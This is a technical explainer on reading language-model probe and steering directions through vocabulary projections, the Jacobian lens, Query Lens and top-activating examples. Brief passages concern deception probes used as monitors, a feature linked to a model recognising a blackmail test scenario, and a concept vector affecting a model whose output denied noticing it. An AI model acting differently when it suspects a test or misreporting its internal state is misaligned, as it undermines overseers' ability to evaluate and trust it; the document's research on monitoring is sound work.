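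How common an emotion word is in English explained only about 2% of the variation in the layer at which it entered the top 1,000 tokens, and 7% for the top 100. The most common third of the emotion words became readable around the same layers as the others.

The vectors themselves also change at this depth. For each layer, Hollowell compared how the 171 vectors were arranged relative to each other with their arrangement at layer 31. The similarity was about 0.90 across layers 12 to 21 and reached 0.98 across layers 22 to 26. This comparison doesn't involve the unembedding matrix, so the improvement in the ranks is probably not just an artifact of the projection.

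Ranks of around 20,000, which Hollowell calls unreadable, are too low to appear in a short list, but a random order would give a median rank of about 128,000. The emotion words were already in the top 8% at layer 21, which suggests that the vectors had some relation to them well before a short list would have shown it. Confirming this would require a comparison with random directions, because ordinary English words might outrank obscure fragments for almost any direction. Even at layer 23, the typical emotion word ranked thousands of places below the part of the list that anyone would print.

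Before interpreting an unfamiliar probe, it helps to test the method on concepts whose words are obvious. For example, we can build difference-of-means vectors for anger or French text and find the layers where their token lists make sense. If the probe's list is unreadable at a layer where these lists are clear, the problem is probably specific to the probe. If all the lists are unreadable, the problem is probably the layer or the code.

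### An accurate probe with no readable tokens

Reasoning models write out many steps before giving an answer, and some of these steps are unnecessary. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, counted a step as important if the model could not reach the correct answer without it. They trained probes to predict importance from the hidden states of five models working on maths problems. Their main probe, a small nonlinear network that took in every layer at once, had an accuracy of around 80% or higher.

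To find out what such a probe had learned, Nikankin and colleagues used a linear version with a separate weight vector for each layer and projected each vector onto the vocabulary. They found no meaningful tokens at any layer, for any model or dataset. At layer 7, for example, one list began with `.fm`, `akus`, `idad`, `kau` and `-Bo`. They suggest that the probes don't work through vocabulary directions that people can easily interpret.

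That may be right, but there are other explanations. For example, they projected the probe's weights rather than its activation pattern, and the two differed greatly in Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes of reasoning steps. Projecting the difference of means at each layer would be an easy follow-up.

Another problem with using all the layers together is that the vector for a single layer may not mean much by itself. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers hold very similar information, and a probe can divide its weights between them in many ways that give nearly the same score. Probes that Nikankin and colleagues trained on individual layers all did about equally well, and none matched the probe that used every layer.

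It is also unclear what a successful list of tokens would look like. A story about pride makes words related to pride more likely, but no word corresponds to "the answer depends on this step" in the same way, and almost anything could follow an important step. A model could represent this property well in a direction that favours no particular token.

### Function vectors that steer but can't be read

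An unreadable list is harder to dismiss when the direction demonstrably affects the model. A function vector is a direction that gets a model to perform a task, such as putting a verb into the past tense, without examples in the prompt. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built these vectors as differences of means, taking the average hidden state at the last token of 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average for 15 prompts without any.

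The study covered 12 tasks and six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Each task had eight prompt templates, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Nadaf built a vector with one template and tested it on another, which gives 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs per task, 672 per model and 4,032 in total. The vectors usually still worked with the new template. For antonyms in the base Llama model, accuracy was 0.74 both on the original template and on the others.

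Steering with the vectors for past tenses, plurals and translation into Spanish exceeded 0.90 accuracy in several of the models. But the 50 highest-ranked tokens for these vectors were incoherent, and included deo, aber, aday and oman. Nadaf counted how many of the 50 matched a correct answer to any question in the task. The average share ranged from 0.3% to 3.5% across models, or fewer than two tokens per list. Nadaf notes that Todd and colleagues had earlier seen the same thing on six tasks.

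Nadaf concludes that a function vector encodes an instruction rather than an answer. This makes sense because the same vector has to produce "Paris" for France and "Tokyo" for Japan, so it can't simply promote one capital. It could still have promoted capitals in general, and the vector for finding a word's first letter did something similar in the base Llama model, where about 82% of its top tokens were single characters, though not the correct letters.

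The projections have two weaknesses that could have made the lists worse. Nadaf applied the final normalisation to the vectors, the step that spoiled several of Hollowell's lists. The vectors also tended to work best when added in early layers, often between layers 2 and 8, while the models' hidden states became readable through the unembedding matrix only from about layer 22 onwards. Nadaf tried to correct for differences between layers by learning a scale and an offset for each coordinate, but the average share of correct answers rose only from 1.8% to 2.3%. That correction can't mix coordinates, so it would miss a rotation or any more complicated change that the later layers make. The Jacobian lens is an attempt to account for those layers.

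Nadaf also applied the ordinary logit lens to hidden states from prompts without examples or steering, to see whether the answer was already visible. Nadaf counted the lens as successful if the correct token was among the top ten in more than 10% of cases at some layer, and steering as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10%. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, both succeeded in 58, only steering in 10, only the lens in three, and neither in one. The gap was most striking for capital cities in the base Llama model, where the best steering accuracy was 88% and the lens never exceeded 5.6%.

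Two things make this gap less surprising. Without steering, the same model named the correct capital only 8% of the time, so there may have been little for the lens to detect. Steering was also scored more leniently, since the answer could appear anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next token.

A further experiment gives better evidence that the lens misses information. Nadaf trained a small nonlinear network to recover the answers from the unsteered hidden states, and a control network to learn shuffled answers. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the correct letter was in the network's top ten 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the lens. The network recovered the answer better than its control in five of the ten cases where only steering had succeeded.

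A direction that is unreadable on its own sometimes becomes readable once the model has processed it. When Nadaf steered the instruction-tuned Mistral model to name the colours of objects and applied the lens to the resulting hidden states, the correct colour was in the top ten 92% of the time, up from 1% without steering. In Llama and Gemma, steering barely changed the lens readings on the tasks where the lens had failed. When a direction's own token list makes no sense, it is therefore worth adding the direction and applying the lens to later hidden states. If the readings remain unclear, the direction may still affect the output.

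### What a clean list supports

A clean list is good evidence that a direction overlaps with the output directions of certain words, but weaker evidence for a precise label. The list for Afraid contains "panic" and "paranoia" but not "afraid" or "fear", so someone who didn't know the intended label might have labeled the vector "panic". Telling similar emotions apart would be even harder, since Hollowell's vectors for afraid and scared have a cosine similarity of 0.987.

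A clean list can also result from the model predicting likely next words. Hidden states help predict the next word, and stories about pride are more likely to continue with words like "beaming". Averaging hidden states over thousands of such stories will capture those predictions, whether or not the model represents pride as a character's state. A probe's list may therefore reflect the vocabulary of the positive examples rather than the property the labels were meant to capture.

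That can be useful for finding flaws in a dataset. At layer 18 of Qwen3-VL, the vector that Xing and colleagues built from photographs of angry faces had top tokens meaning "suit", "father and son", "wife" and "renown". None of these is about anger, and they might reflect who appeared in the angry photographs. By layer 24, the top tokens had shifted to words such as "brutal", so someone who looked only at that layer would have had no reason to check the photographs.

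### Why picking tokens by eye misleads

When we know a vector's label, we can easily pick out the tokens that fit it from a long list and ignore the others. The five highest tokens for the Inspired vector in Gemma were "neglected", "excited", "inspired", "dusty" and "ideas". Knowing the label, we notice "excited", "inspired" and "ideas". If someone had told us that the vector represented abandoned buildings, we would have noticed "neglected" and "dusty".

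The importance probes are a more worrying example, because nobody knew in advance what they detect. At layer 23, six of the ten highest tokens in one list were three-digit numbers, such as 037, 770 and 944. But Nikankin and colleagues found only a low correlation between the number of numerals in a step and their main probe's predictions, and the lists they print for other layers show no such pattern. The layer 23 list could therefore easily mislead a reader into thinking that the probe detects steps containing calculations, which would be plausible for maths problems.

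This kind of error is likely to happen by chance. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a vocabulary could pass as related to the concept we are looking for. A random list of 50 tokens would then contain at least one of them about 40% of the time, and checking 50 tokens at each end of the ranking raises this to 63%. Checking several layers as well makes finding one almost certain.

Choosing the words beforehand makes a chance match much less likely. If we write down ten tokens for guilt before looking, a random ordering of Gemma's vocabulary has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of putting any of them in the top five. By this standard, the list for Guilty is much better evidence than it appears, even though four of its five tokens are junk. The calculation assumes that every token is equally likely to rank highly, so it's safer to measure how often the chosen words reach the top five for random directions.

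How researchers present their lists matters for the same reason. Xing and colleagues show selected tokens in the main text and the complete top four in an appendix. For the disgust vector from photographs at layer 24 of Qwen3-VL, those four are the Chinese words for "mouth", "brow", "uncomfortable" and "aversion". Readers need to know that two of the four name parts of a face to judge whether the vector represents disgust or the facial expression that goes with it.

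## Vocabulary rankings that account for later layers

For a probe direction from the middle of a model, the direct projection uₜ·v leaves out the many layers between that direction and the logits. *U-Space* (2026) notes that this amounts to replacing the later layers with the identity, the map that returns every vector unchanged. This leads to two kinds of error. The later layers may use different coordinates, so that a concept has a different direction by the end of the model. They may also act on the direction, for example by responding to a direction for France and adding one that promotes "Paris".

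Suppose the only later layer maps a two-dimensional hidden state (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + 3x₂, x₂). The probe direction is v = (0, 1), and the unembedding rows are (1, 0) for token A and (0, 1) for token B. Direct projection scores A at 0 and B at 1. But adding v before the later layer changes the final hidden state by (3, 1), which raises A's logit by 3 and B's by only 1, so direct projection ranks the tokens in the wrong order.

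### The tuned lens

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues proposed an early correction called the tuned lens. For each layer, they trained a matrix A and an offset b so that unembedding Ah + b, where h is a hidden state from that layer, matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible.

The tuned lens suits hidden states better than probe directions. Its offset adds the same amount to a token's score for every direction, so a ranking for v should omit it. Without the offset, the tuned lens may differ little from direct projection. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the offset accounts for almost all of the difference between the two methods in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the trained matrix is close to the identity.

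Another problem is that a matrix trained to predict the output learns whatever correlates with that output. On a question that required Claude to think of Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks.

### Deriving the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens to measure cause and effect instead. Anthropic published it on 6 July 2026, the date on Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The derivation starts with a small change v to the hidden state h at one layer and one token position p. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final hidden state z at position p and, through attention, at later positions q. For a small enough change, the effect is approximately linear:

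Δz_q ≈ (∂z_q/∂h_p)·v

The matrix ∂z_q/∂h_p is called a Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final state changes with coordinate j of the earlier state.

This matrix describes a single pair of positions in a single prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over all pairs with q ≥ p and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles pretraining data. The result is one matrix per layer:

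J = average of ∂z_q/∂h_p

Multiplying by the unembedding matrix W_U turns the expected change in the final state into token scores. For a bare direction v, the scores are W_U J v, and the score of token t is

sₜ = uₜ·(Jv) = (Jᵀuₜ)·v

In the second form, each token has its own direction at the probe's layer, Jᵀuₜ, which Gurnee and colleagues call its lens vector. If J were the identity, the lens vector would be the ordinary unembedding row, and the method would reduce to direct projection. In the two-coordinate example, J has rows (1, 3) and (0, 1), which gives the correct scores of 3 and 1.

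Computing all of J takes one backward pass per coordinate of the final state for every prompt, or 4,608 passes per prompt in Gemma 2 27B, although these can run in batches. *Jacobian Lens*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has ready-made matrices for some models. Someone with only one direction can avoid most of this computation, since the ranking needs only Jv. They can add a tiny multiple of v to the hidden states at every position, run the remaining layers, and average the change in the final states. This gives Jv up to a constant factor, which doesn't affect the ranking. The Jacobian lens therefore estimates the average effect of very weak steering, over ordinary text and over both current and later tokens.

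As with direct projection, v should be the activation pattern or the difference of means. The cosine baseline for direct projection no longer applies, because J stretches some directions much more than others, so unrelated directions can end up with similar token lists. The baseline should instead use random directions and shuffled-label probes, passed through the same J as the real probe direction.

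Gurnee and colleagues tried several variations and found little difference between them. Their default for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes added meaningless tokens to the lists.

### Whether to include the final normalisation

The Jacobian stops at the final hidden state, before the model normalises it, so the normalisation remains a separate choice. When Gurnee and colleagues apply the lens to a hidden state h, they normalise Jh and then unembed it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the resulting logit as

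uₜ·(ΓJh) / r(Jh)

where Γ is a diagonal matrix of the learned gains and r is the root-mean-square size. As with direct projection, dividing by r doesn't affect the ranking for a bare direction, so the choice is between W_U J v and W_U Γ J v.

There is more reason to include the gains here than with direct projection, because Hollowell's objection concerned vectors taken straight from a middle layer, while Jv is an estimate of a change in the final hidden state. But the gains also multiply any error in that estimate.

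Researchers have made both choices. Gurnee and colleagues define the lens vectors as the rows of W_U J, without a separate gain. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which interprets features directly from a model's weights, includes the final normalisation when scoring output tokens. Both lists are worth printing here too.

### Tests and replications

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues collected six kinds of prompt in which the model must infer a known intermediate concept, such as Mars, that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how often each lens ranked that concept near the top at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over direct projection was small for two-step factual questions and word associations but large for multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typos. On the Mars question, direct projection returned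 fragments such as "vah" and "valea" until 58% of the way through the model.

The two methods agree closely in the last several layers, so the correction matters mainly for probes from the middle of a model. Gurnee and colleagues still describe direct projection as very useful in practice.

The forum post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* did not reproduce the advantage. It compared how highly the two lenses ranked the correct answer, and the Jacobian lens ranked it lower in all 11 layers tested. The Jacobian lens placed the answer in the thousands through most of the model and reached single digits only at the last layer. Fitting the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 gave essentially the same result. A lack of data probably doesn't explain the failure, since Gurnee and colleagues' lens beat both alternatives on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with as few as ten prompts.

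The choice of measure may explain part of the failure. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens predicts a model's next token worse than direct projection does in most layers, which they consider acceptable because they are looking for intermediate concepts. A test that rewards early prediction of the answer will favour the other lenses. But according to the post, the Jacobian lens did worse even on the task where its theory predicts it should do better. Its advantage may therefore depend on the model, and GPT-2 is far smaller than the Claude models in the original study.

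Results on larger open models are more favourable. Anthropic invited commentaries from outside researchers (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The commentary by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, includes an independent replication of some of the findings. *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* mentions that researchers have replicated many of the key results on Qwen3.6-27B. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic also requested, accepts the key claims and expects the lens to be a "useful (but limited) tool", for instance to generate hypotheses about odd behaviour during audits. It seems right to trust a probe's token list to the same degree.

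Anyone who reimplements the method should check their code numerically before interpreting its rankings. *JLence*, a reimplementation for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models, compares its Jacobian with the measured effect of small changes to the hidden state, and the two agree to within 1–2%.

### Readings of probe and steering directions

Most of these tests applied the lens to hidden states, but some applied it to fixed directions. For one sparse autoencoder feature in Gurnee and colleagues' study, the top lens tokens included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The feature was most active on technical prose, including passages about neutron capture and the Hubble constant. Someone reading those passages might have labelled it "technical exposition", but they turned out to include hoax and April Fools' papers. The feature was also active on a test scenario in which the model has an opportunity to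 blackmail an executive. With the feature suppressed, the model remarked that the scenario was a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28.

That result is unusually good. Only about 15% of features had sharply peaked lens scores at the best layer, leaving out those that simply predict the next token. Features outside this group mostly responded to syntax and formatting, such as section headers in academic papers, and their top tokens were unrelated to what activated them. A probe that has learned question format, like Devbunova's, might well give an equally meaningless list.

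Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to difference-of-means probes for unspoken intermediate concepts, such as China in a question about a country that the prompt only hints at. Instead of ranking tokens, they approximated each probe as a sum of up to 25 lens vectors with positive coefficients:

v ≈ a₁ℓ₁ + … + a₂₅ℓ₂₅

A greedy algorithm called gradient pursuit chooses the lens vectors ℓ and their coefficients. This avoids filling the list with near-duplicates, because once the sum includes one form of a word, a second form adds little. Since the coefficients can't be negative, interpreting the other end of a probe requires a second run on −v.

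The lens vectors accounted for only 10–15% of a typical probe's variance, but that part affected the model's answers more than the rest did. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept's direction for another's, such as France's for China's, on 90 questions. Swapping only the part made of lens vectors changed the answer to fit the new concept on 61% of questions, while swapping only the remainder did so on 28%. A token list can therefore describe a small part of a probe and still identify the part that most affects the model's answers.

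The remainder may matter for other things. Viswanath split concept vectors the same way in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and reports in a forum comment that the remainder affected the model even when the model's output denied noticing anything. A monitor's score depends on the whole vector, so the share of variance that the lens vectors explain belongs next to any such list.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses both the ranking and the sparse sum to interpret directions for a model's assistant persona. None of these studies tests the lens on the weights of a trained classifier. The filter problem is a reason to expect worse lists from weights than from differences of means, but how much worse is unknown.

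### Where the lens gives little

The lists are noisy in roughly the first third of a model's layers, where the token scores are distributed much like random noise and the lens vectors lie close to a small subspace. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether early layers lack content that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to detect it. Nadaf's function vectors tended to work best in early layers, so the Jacobian lens may not make them any more readable. In the last few layers, the lists mostly show the next token.

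The lens can only return single tokens. Claude's vocabulary has no token for "photosynthesis" or "blackmail", so the lens can return at best "phot" or "black". Gurnee and colleagues instead built vectors for about 12,700 common words from passages that lead up to each word. For each word, they took the mean hidden state at the end of its passages, subtracted the mean for the other words, and multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix, much as in a least-squares probe. These vectors identified long words about as well as short ones, but each vector takes a few hundred runs of the model to build, and some words appeared near the top of many unrelated lists.

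Averaging can also hide a strong effect. Suppose a truth direction raises the logit of "yes" by 2 after "Is this correct?" and lowers it by 2 after "Is this wrong?" If both questions are equally common, the average effect is zero and "yes" doesn't appear in the list, even though the direction affects every answer. Computing the Jacobian separately for each type of prompt would reveal both effects. Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from restricting the text they averaged over, but they tested for concepts in hidden states, so they might not have detected effects that reverse between contexts.

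The lens identifies what a direction makes the model more likely to say, which can differ from what the direction represents. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the lens component for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Another experiment used a linear probe for tense with its lens components removed. Past-tense sentences raised the probe's score by about six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens rankings. This shows that a model can represent tense in directions the lens does not name, so an unreadable list is weak evidence that a probe has learned nothing meaningful.

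### Query Lens

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, derived a similar correction for sparse autoencoder features and tested it on the features' own directions. They write the effect of the later layers as a product with two factors per layer, one for attention and one for the feed-forward block:

(I + J_feed-forward)(I + J_attention)

Here I is the identity, and each J is the Jacobian of one block on a reference input. Expanding the product gives one term for each route a direction can take through the model. Direct projection keeps only the term in which the direction skips every block.

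To test the token lists, Lee, Bang and colleagues amplified each feature after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and recorded the 25 tokens whose ranks rose most. The table shows the average percentage of those tokens that also appeared in each method's top 25.

| Model | Direct projection | Tuned lens | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1 | 5.4 | 10.6 |
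| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3 | 8.1 | 9.4 |

Query Lens did best on every model, and its lead grew with the number of layers between the feature and the output. Its result on GPT-2 Small suggests that accounting for later layers can help even in a small, old model, although Query Lens uses a different calculation from the Jacobian lens that failed to replicate. The tuned lens did no better than direct projection. Lee, Bang and colleagues attribute this to its training on whole hidden states, which differ in size and structure from a single feature direction. Probe directions also differ from hidden states in these ways.

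The gains are modest, though. For the two largest models, the 95% confidence intervals for direct projection and Query Lens overlap. Even at the best score, 15.2%, the list contained fewer than four of the 25 tokens that steering promoted most. The token list is therefore best treated as a first guess about what a probe direction does to the output, to be checked by steering with it.

Query Lens also has a version for detectors, which is relevant to probe weights. Instead of following a direction forward to the output, it follows an encoder direction back to the input embeddings. Replacing the encoder direction with a probe's weights w gives

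g = (∂h/∂e)ᵀw

where e is the embedding of an input token and h is the hidden state that the probe scores. The vector g is the change in the embedding that would raise the probe's score fastest. Each candidate token is then ranked by how well g matches the change from the current token's embedding to the candidate's.

For each feature, Lee, Bang and colleagues collected at least 20 sentences that activated it and took the token that activated it most in each. In GPT-2 Small, 39% of those tokens appeared in this version's top 25, up from 8% when they compared the encoder direction directly with the embeddings. In the other three models, the share rose from 2% or less to between 14% and 22%.

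They tested this only on sparse autoencoder features, many of which respond to particular words. It might work equally well on a probe that has memorised which words go with which label, and would be an easy way to detect such a probe. A probe for deception is harder to interpret this way, because its score may depend on how several sentences fit together, and no single replacement token can show that.

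## Finding the inputs that score highest

Token lists describe what a direction does to a model's output. To find out which inputs raise a probe's score, we can run the model on a large amount of text, score every token, and read the passages where the score is highest, called the probe's top-activating examples. Reading them can reveal a cue in the training data that we wouldn't have thought to test for.

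### Collecting the examples

The text searched should come from outside the probe's training set. If that set contrasts honest answers with deceptive ones, its highest-scoring examples will be deceptive answers whichever cue the probe has learned. In ordinary web text, deception, formal tone and prompt format vary more independently, so the top examples can show which of them raises the score. Recent studies have searched about 3 million to 25 million tokens. Adding text from the setting where the probe will run also helps, because a concept that is rare on the web may otherwise be missing.

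For a deployed probe, we should score inputs by w·x, where w is the probe's weights rather than its activation pattern, and x comes from the same layer and the same kind of position as in training. If the probe was trained on averages over whole replies, we should score averages over whole passages. Xing and colleagues similarly ranked images by the cosine similarity between an emotion vector and each image's average hidden state, and this retrieved pictures of the matching emotion.

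The dot product and the cosine can rank tokens differently. The dot product equals the cosine times the lengths of w and x, so it favours tokens with large hidden states. Ranking by dot product shows which tokens would set off a monitor, while ranking by cosine shows which hidden states point most nearly along the direction. Hidden states also share a large common component. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, subtract the corpus mean μ before computing some of their cosines. Subtracting μ doesn't change a dot-product ranking, because w·(x − μ) = w·x − w·μ and w·μ is the same for every token.

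Each example needs its context. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the scored token and up to 32 tokens before it. Text after the token can't affect the score in a model that processes text from left to right. Web text is also repetitive, so copies of a single licence notice could fill the whole list. Keeping one example per document and dropping texts that share long runs of words prevents this.

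The top-scoring examples alone don't show how broad a description should be. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. A probe's scores are almost never exactly zero, so we would take quantiles of all its scores instead. If the top twenty examples are about courtrooms and those around the 99th percentile are about arguments in general, "courtroom" is too narrow a label. The lowest-scoring texts show what the probe treats as the other class. We should also collect the same lists for some random directions and for probes trained on shuffled labels, for comparison.

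### Why a probe is harder to read than a sparse feature

Most sparse autoencoder features are inactive on most text. In the smallest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained, a typical feature was active on fewer than 1 token in 3,000. To describe such a feature, we look for what those few tokens have in common, and all the other tokens are clear negatives. A probe, however, gives every token a score, and no natural threshold separates the tokens it responds to from the rest.

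A probe can also combine several concepts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) imagine a dataset in which every sentence expresses exactly one concept, and a direction that is the sum of ten concept directions. The ten highest-scoring sentences might include one for each concept, and a reader would see no pattern. The problem is harder to notice when one concept produces much larger scores than the others, because its sentences will fill the list and the reader will arrive at a clear description that leaves out the other nine. Researchers at Anthropic read the highest-scoring texts for probe directions built from a few examples and could not make sense of the directions.

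### A probe that had learned punctuation

The method worked well on a probe for AI-written text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 datasets, one of which contrasts human-written text with text by ChatGPT-3.5. The probes used the hidden state at the last token of each text.

The first clue was a sparse autoencoder feature that separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82. A language model had described this feature as responding to "statistical or numerical data and measurements", but it was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues then looked at the last token of each text in the dataset and found that AI texts ended in a full stop more often than human texts, which more often ended in a space.

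Kantamneni and colleagues then ran an ordinary logistic-regression probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and averaged its score for each distinct token. At least six of the ten highest-scoring tokens contained a full stop, including `!).` and `.).`. The top token was the marker that opens every text, which often has an unusually large hidden state and is best listed separately. They conclude that the probe alone could have exposed the flaw, which seems right, although they already knew what to look for.

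Averaging scores by token works well for finding this kind of flaw because the cue is the token itself. A full stop followed by a quotation mark scored 5.9 on average over 975 occurrences, which must have followed sentences on many subjects.

Extreme scores within the labelled data can also reveal labelling errors. Kantamneni and colleagues searched a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for ones labelled grammatical that the probe confidently classified as ungrammatical. One was "Rub the cloth on the baby torn." When three language models judged 1,000 sentences from the dataset, their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. An example that seems to contradict an interpretation of the probe may therefore be mislabelled.

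### Emotion vectors on 25 million tokens

Hollowell tested how far top-scoring tokens can be trusted when the intended meaning is known, by scoring 47,274 documents (25.1 million tokens) of web text, chatbot conversations and other sources with the 171 emotion vectors from Gemma 2 27B. The table shows where each vector's highest score fell.

| Highest-scoring token | Share of vectors |
|---|---|
| Numeral | 21.1% |
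| Punctuation or symbol | 13.5% |
| Whitespace | 11.7% |
| Function word, such as "the" | 6.4% |
| Anything else | 47.4% |

The first four rows add up to 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%). The true share of uninformative peaks is probably higher, because Hollowell didn't judge whether the remaining words fit their emotions.

Random directions peak on these kinds of token more often than the emotion vectors do. Hollowell put 200 random directions through the same procedure, and 66.0% of their peaks fell on such tokens, against 51.5% for the emotion vectors in the same comparison. So extreme scores in this corpus tend to fall on these tokens whichever direction is used.

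Many of the peaks also make sense in context, because the passage is about the emotion even though the token isn't. All 36 numerals came from placeholders that replace people's names in a chatbot dataset, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed". The placeholder format may cause the high scores. Hollowell also mentions a 2023 finding by Tigges and colleagues that language models partly summarise the sentiment of a text at names and punctuation.

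Among the top twenty documents for each vector, 148 in total contained the emotion's own word, but that word was the highest-scoring token in only 9 of them (6.1%). This is still far above the 0.1% or so expected by chance for a word that occurs once in a document of about 1,150 tokens, the average length of the top documents. The vectors do respond to the word, but they usually respond more strongly to something else nearby.

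Hollowell concludes that the vectors pick out emotional passages, but that their scores often peak away from the emotional part of the passage. This judgement is qualitative and has exceptions. Most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content. Their peaks fell on contractions such as "didn't" and on citations, and a patent for a combustion engine appeared in both lists.

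Both the AI-text probe and the emotion vectors often scored highest on punctuation, but for different reasons. We can tell these cases apart by comparing scores for the same token in different passages. If full stops score highly everywhere, the probe has probably learned punctuation, but if they score highly only after angry sentences, it is responding to the context. We can also print the whole passage with every high-scoring token shaded, as Hollowell does for tokens above each vector's 90th percentile.

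Top examples are poor at distinguishing similar directions. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family had the same top token, a numeral in one chatbot conversation. The top-twenty lists for sixteen fear-related vectors had only 72 distinct peaks among their 320 entries. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages, and many of the fear passages described physical symptoms such as a racing heart. Someone reading one of these lists could conclude that the vector represents fear, but not which kind. Scoring the corpus on the difference between two such vectors might show what separates them.

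Hollowell also measured how much higher each vector's scores were on its own emotion's stories than on ordinary text. The gap ranged from 1.01 to 3.86 standard deviations of the ordinary-text scores, with a median of 2.08. Vectors for vague distress, such as "troubled" and "upset", had the smallest gaps, and the vector for "playful" had the largest. Hollowell built the vectors from these stories, so high scores on them are expected and the gap is not independent evidence of meaning.

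The size of the gap does matter for reading top examples, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose scores on ordinary text follow a bell curve, and 1 token in 1,000 comes from a passage about the emotion, with its score shifted up by the gap. If we set a threshold that only ten ordinary tokens in 25 million exceed, we would expect about 1 token from the emotion passages above it with a gap of 1.01, 54 with a gap of 2.08, and 3,500 with a gap of 3.86. A vector with a small gap could therefore carry real information even if its top examples are almost all noise.

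A small gap and irrelevant passages can also indicate a bad probe. Hollowell recounts that Sofroniew and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe for a character's lasting emotional state. The passages that scored highest had little emotional content, and the probe's scores on natural documents were very low, which the researchers interpreted as overfitting.

### The BERT illusion

A clear pattern in the top examples can also be misleading. Bolukbasi and colleagues ran BERT, a language model from 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four collections and took one 768-dimensional vector per sentence from the last layer. For a given coordinate, they then read the ten highest-scoring sentences in each collection.

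For coordinate 221, the top-scoring questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World". In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described dated events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In a set of novels, the top sentences were about people taking objects out of pockets and cases. Any one of these lists would have supported a confident label. On average, the coordinates studied had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

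The same thing happened with random directions. Pairs of annotators looked for patterns without knowing how the ten sentences had been chosen.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores on one coordinate | 25 | 80% |
| Highest scores on a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% |

The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the study gives no confidence intervals. With samples this small, the true rates for coordinates and random directions could differ by 20 percentage points. But random directions clearly do usually produce a pattern, so finding a pattern is weak evidence that a direction means anything.

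Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the sentences that score highest along a direction differ between collections. Second, sentences with similar vectors tend to have similar content. The sentences furthest along any direction often lie close together, so they have something in common even if the direction is arbitrary. Third, some annotators see patterns more readily than others. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

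Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by score and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from the lowest-scoring group to the highest. This happened for 23–30% of coordinate-word pairs in any one collection, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, still far more than expected by chance.

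We can adapt this test to a probe by checking, in several unrelated corpora, whether the proposed concept becomes steadily more common as the score rises. If the concept appears only among the top-scoring examples from one corpus, the label may describe that corpus better than it describes the probe.

### Tests on directions with known meanings

De Schamphelaere and colleagues recently measured how often a concept can be identified from its vector's top-scoring examples in a current model, Qwen3.6-27B. They built difference-of-means vectors for 334 concepts and searched 10 million tokens of web text for the eight passages that best matched each vector. A language model then read the passages and picked the concept from ten candidates. It was right 61.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. With texts known to express the concept, it was right 99.4% of the time, so most of the errors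 came from the retrieved passages.

The top examples were therefore informative but less reliable than the Jacobian lens. The same judge identified 85.3% of the concepts from a summary of the lens's ten highest-scoring tokens.

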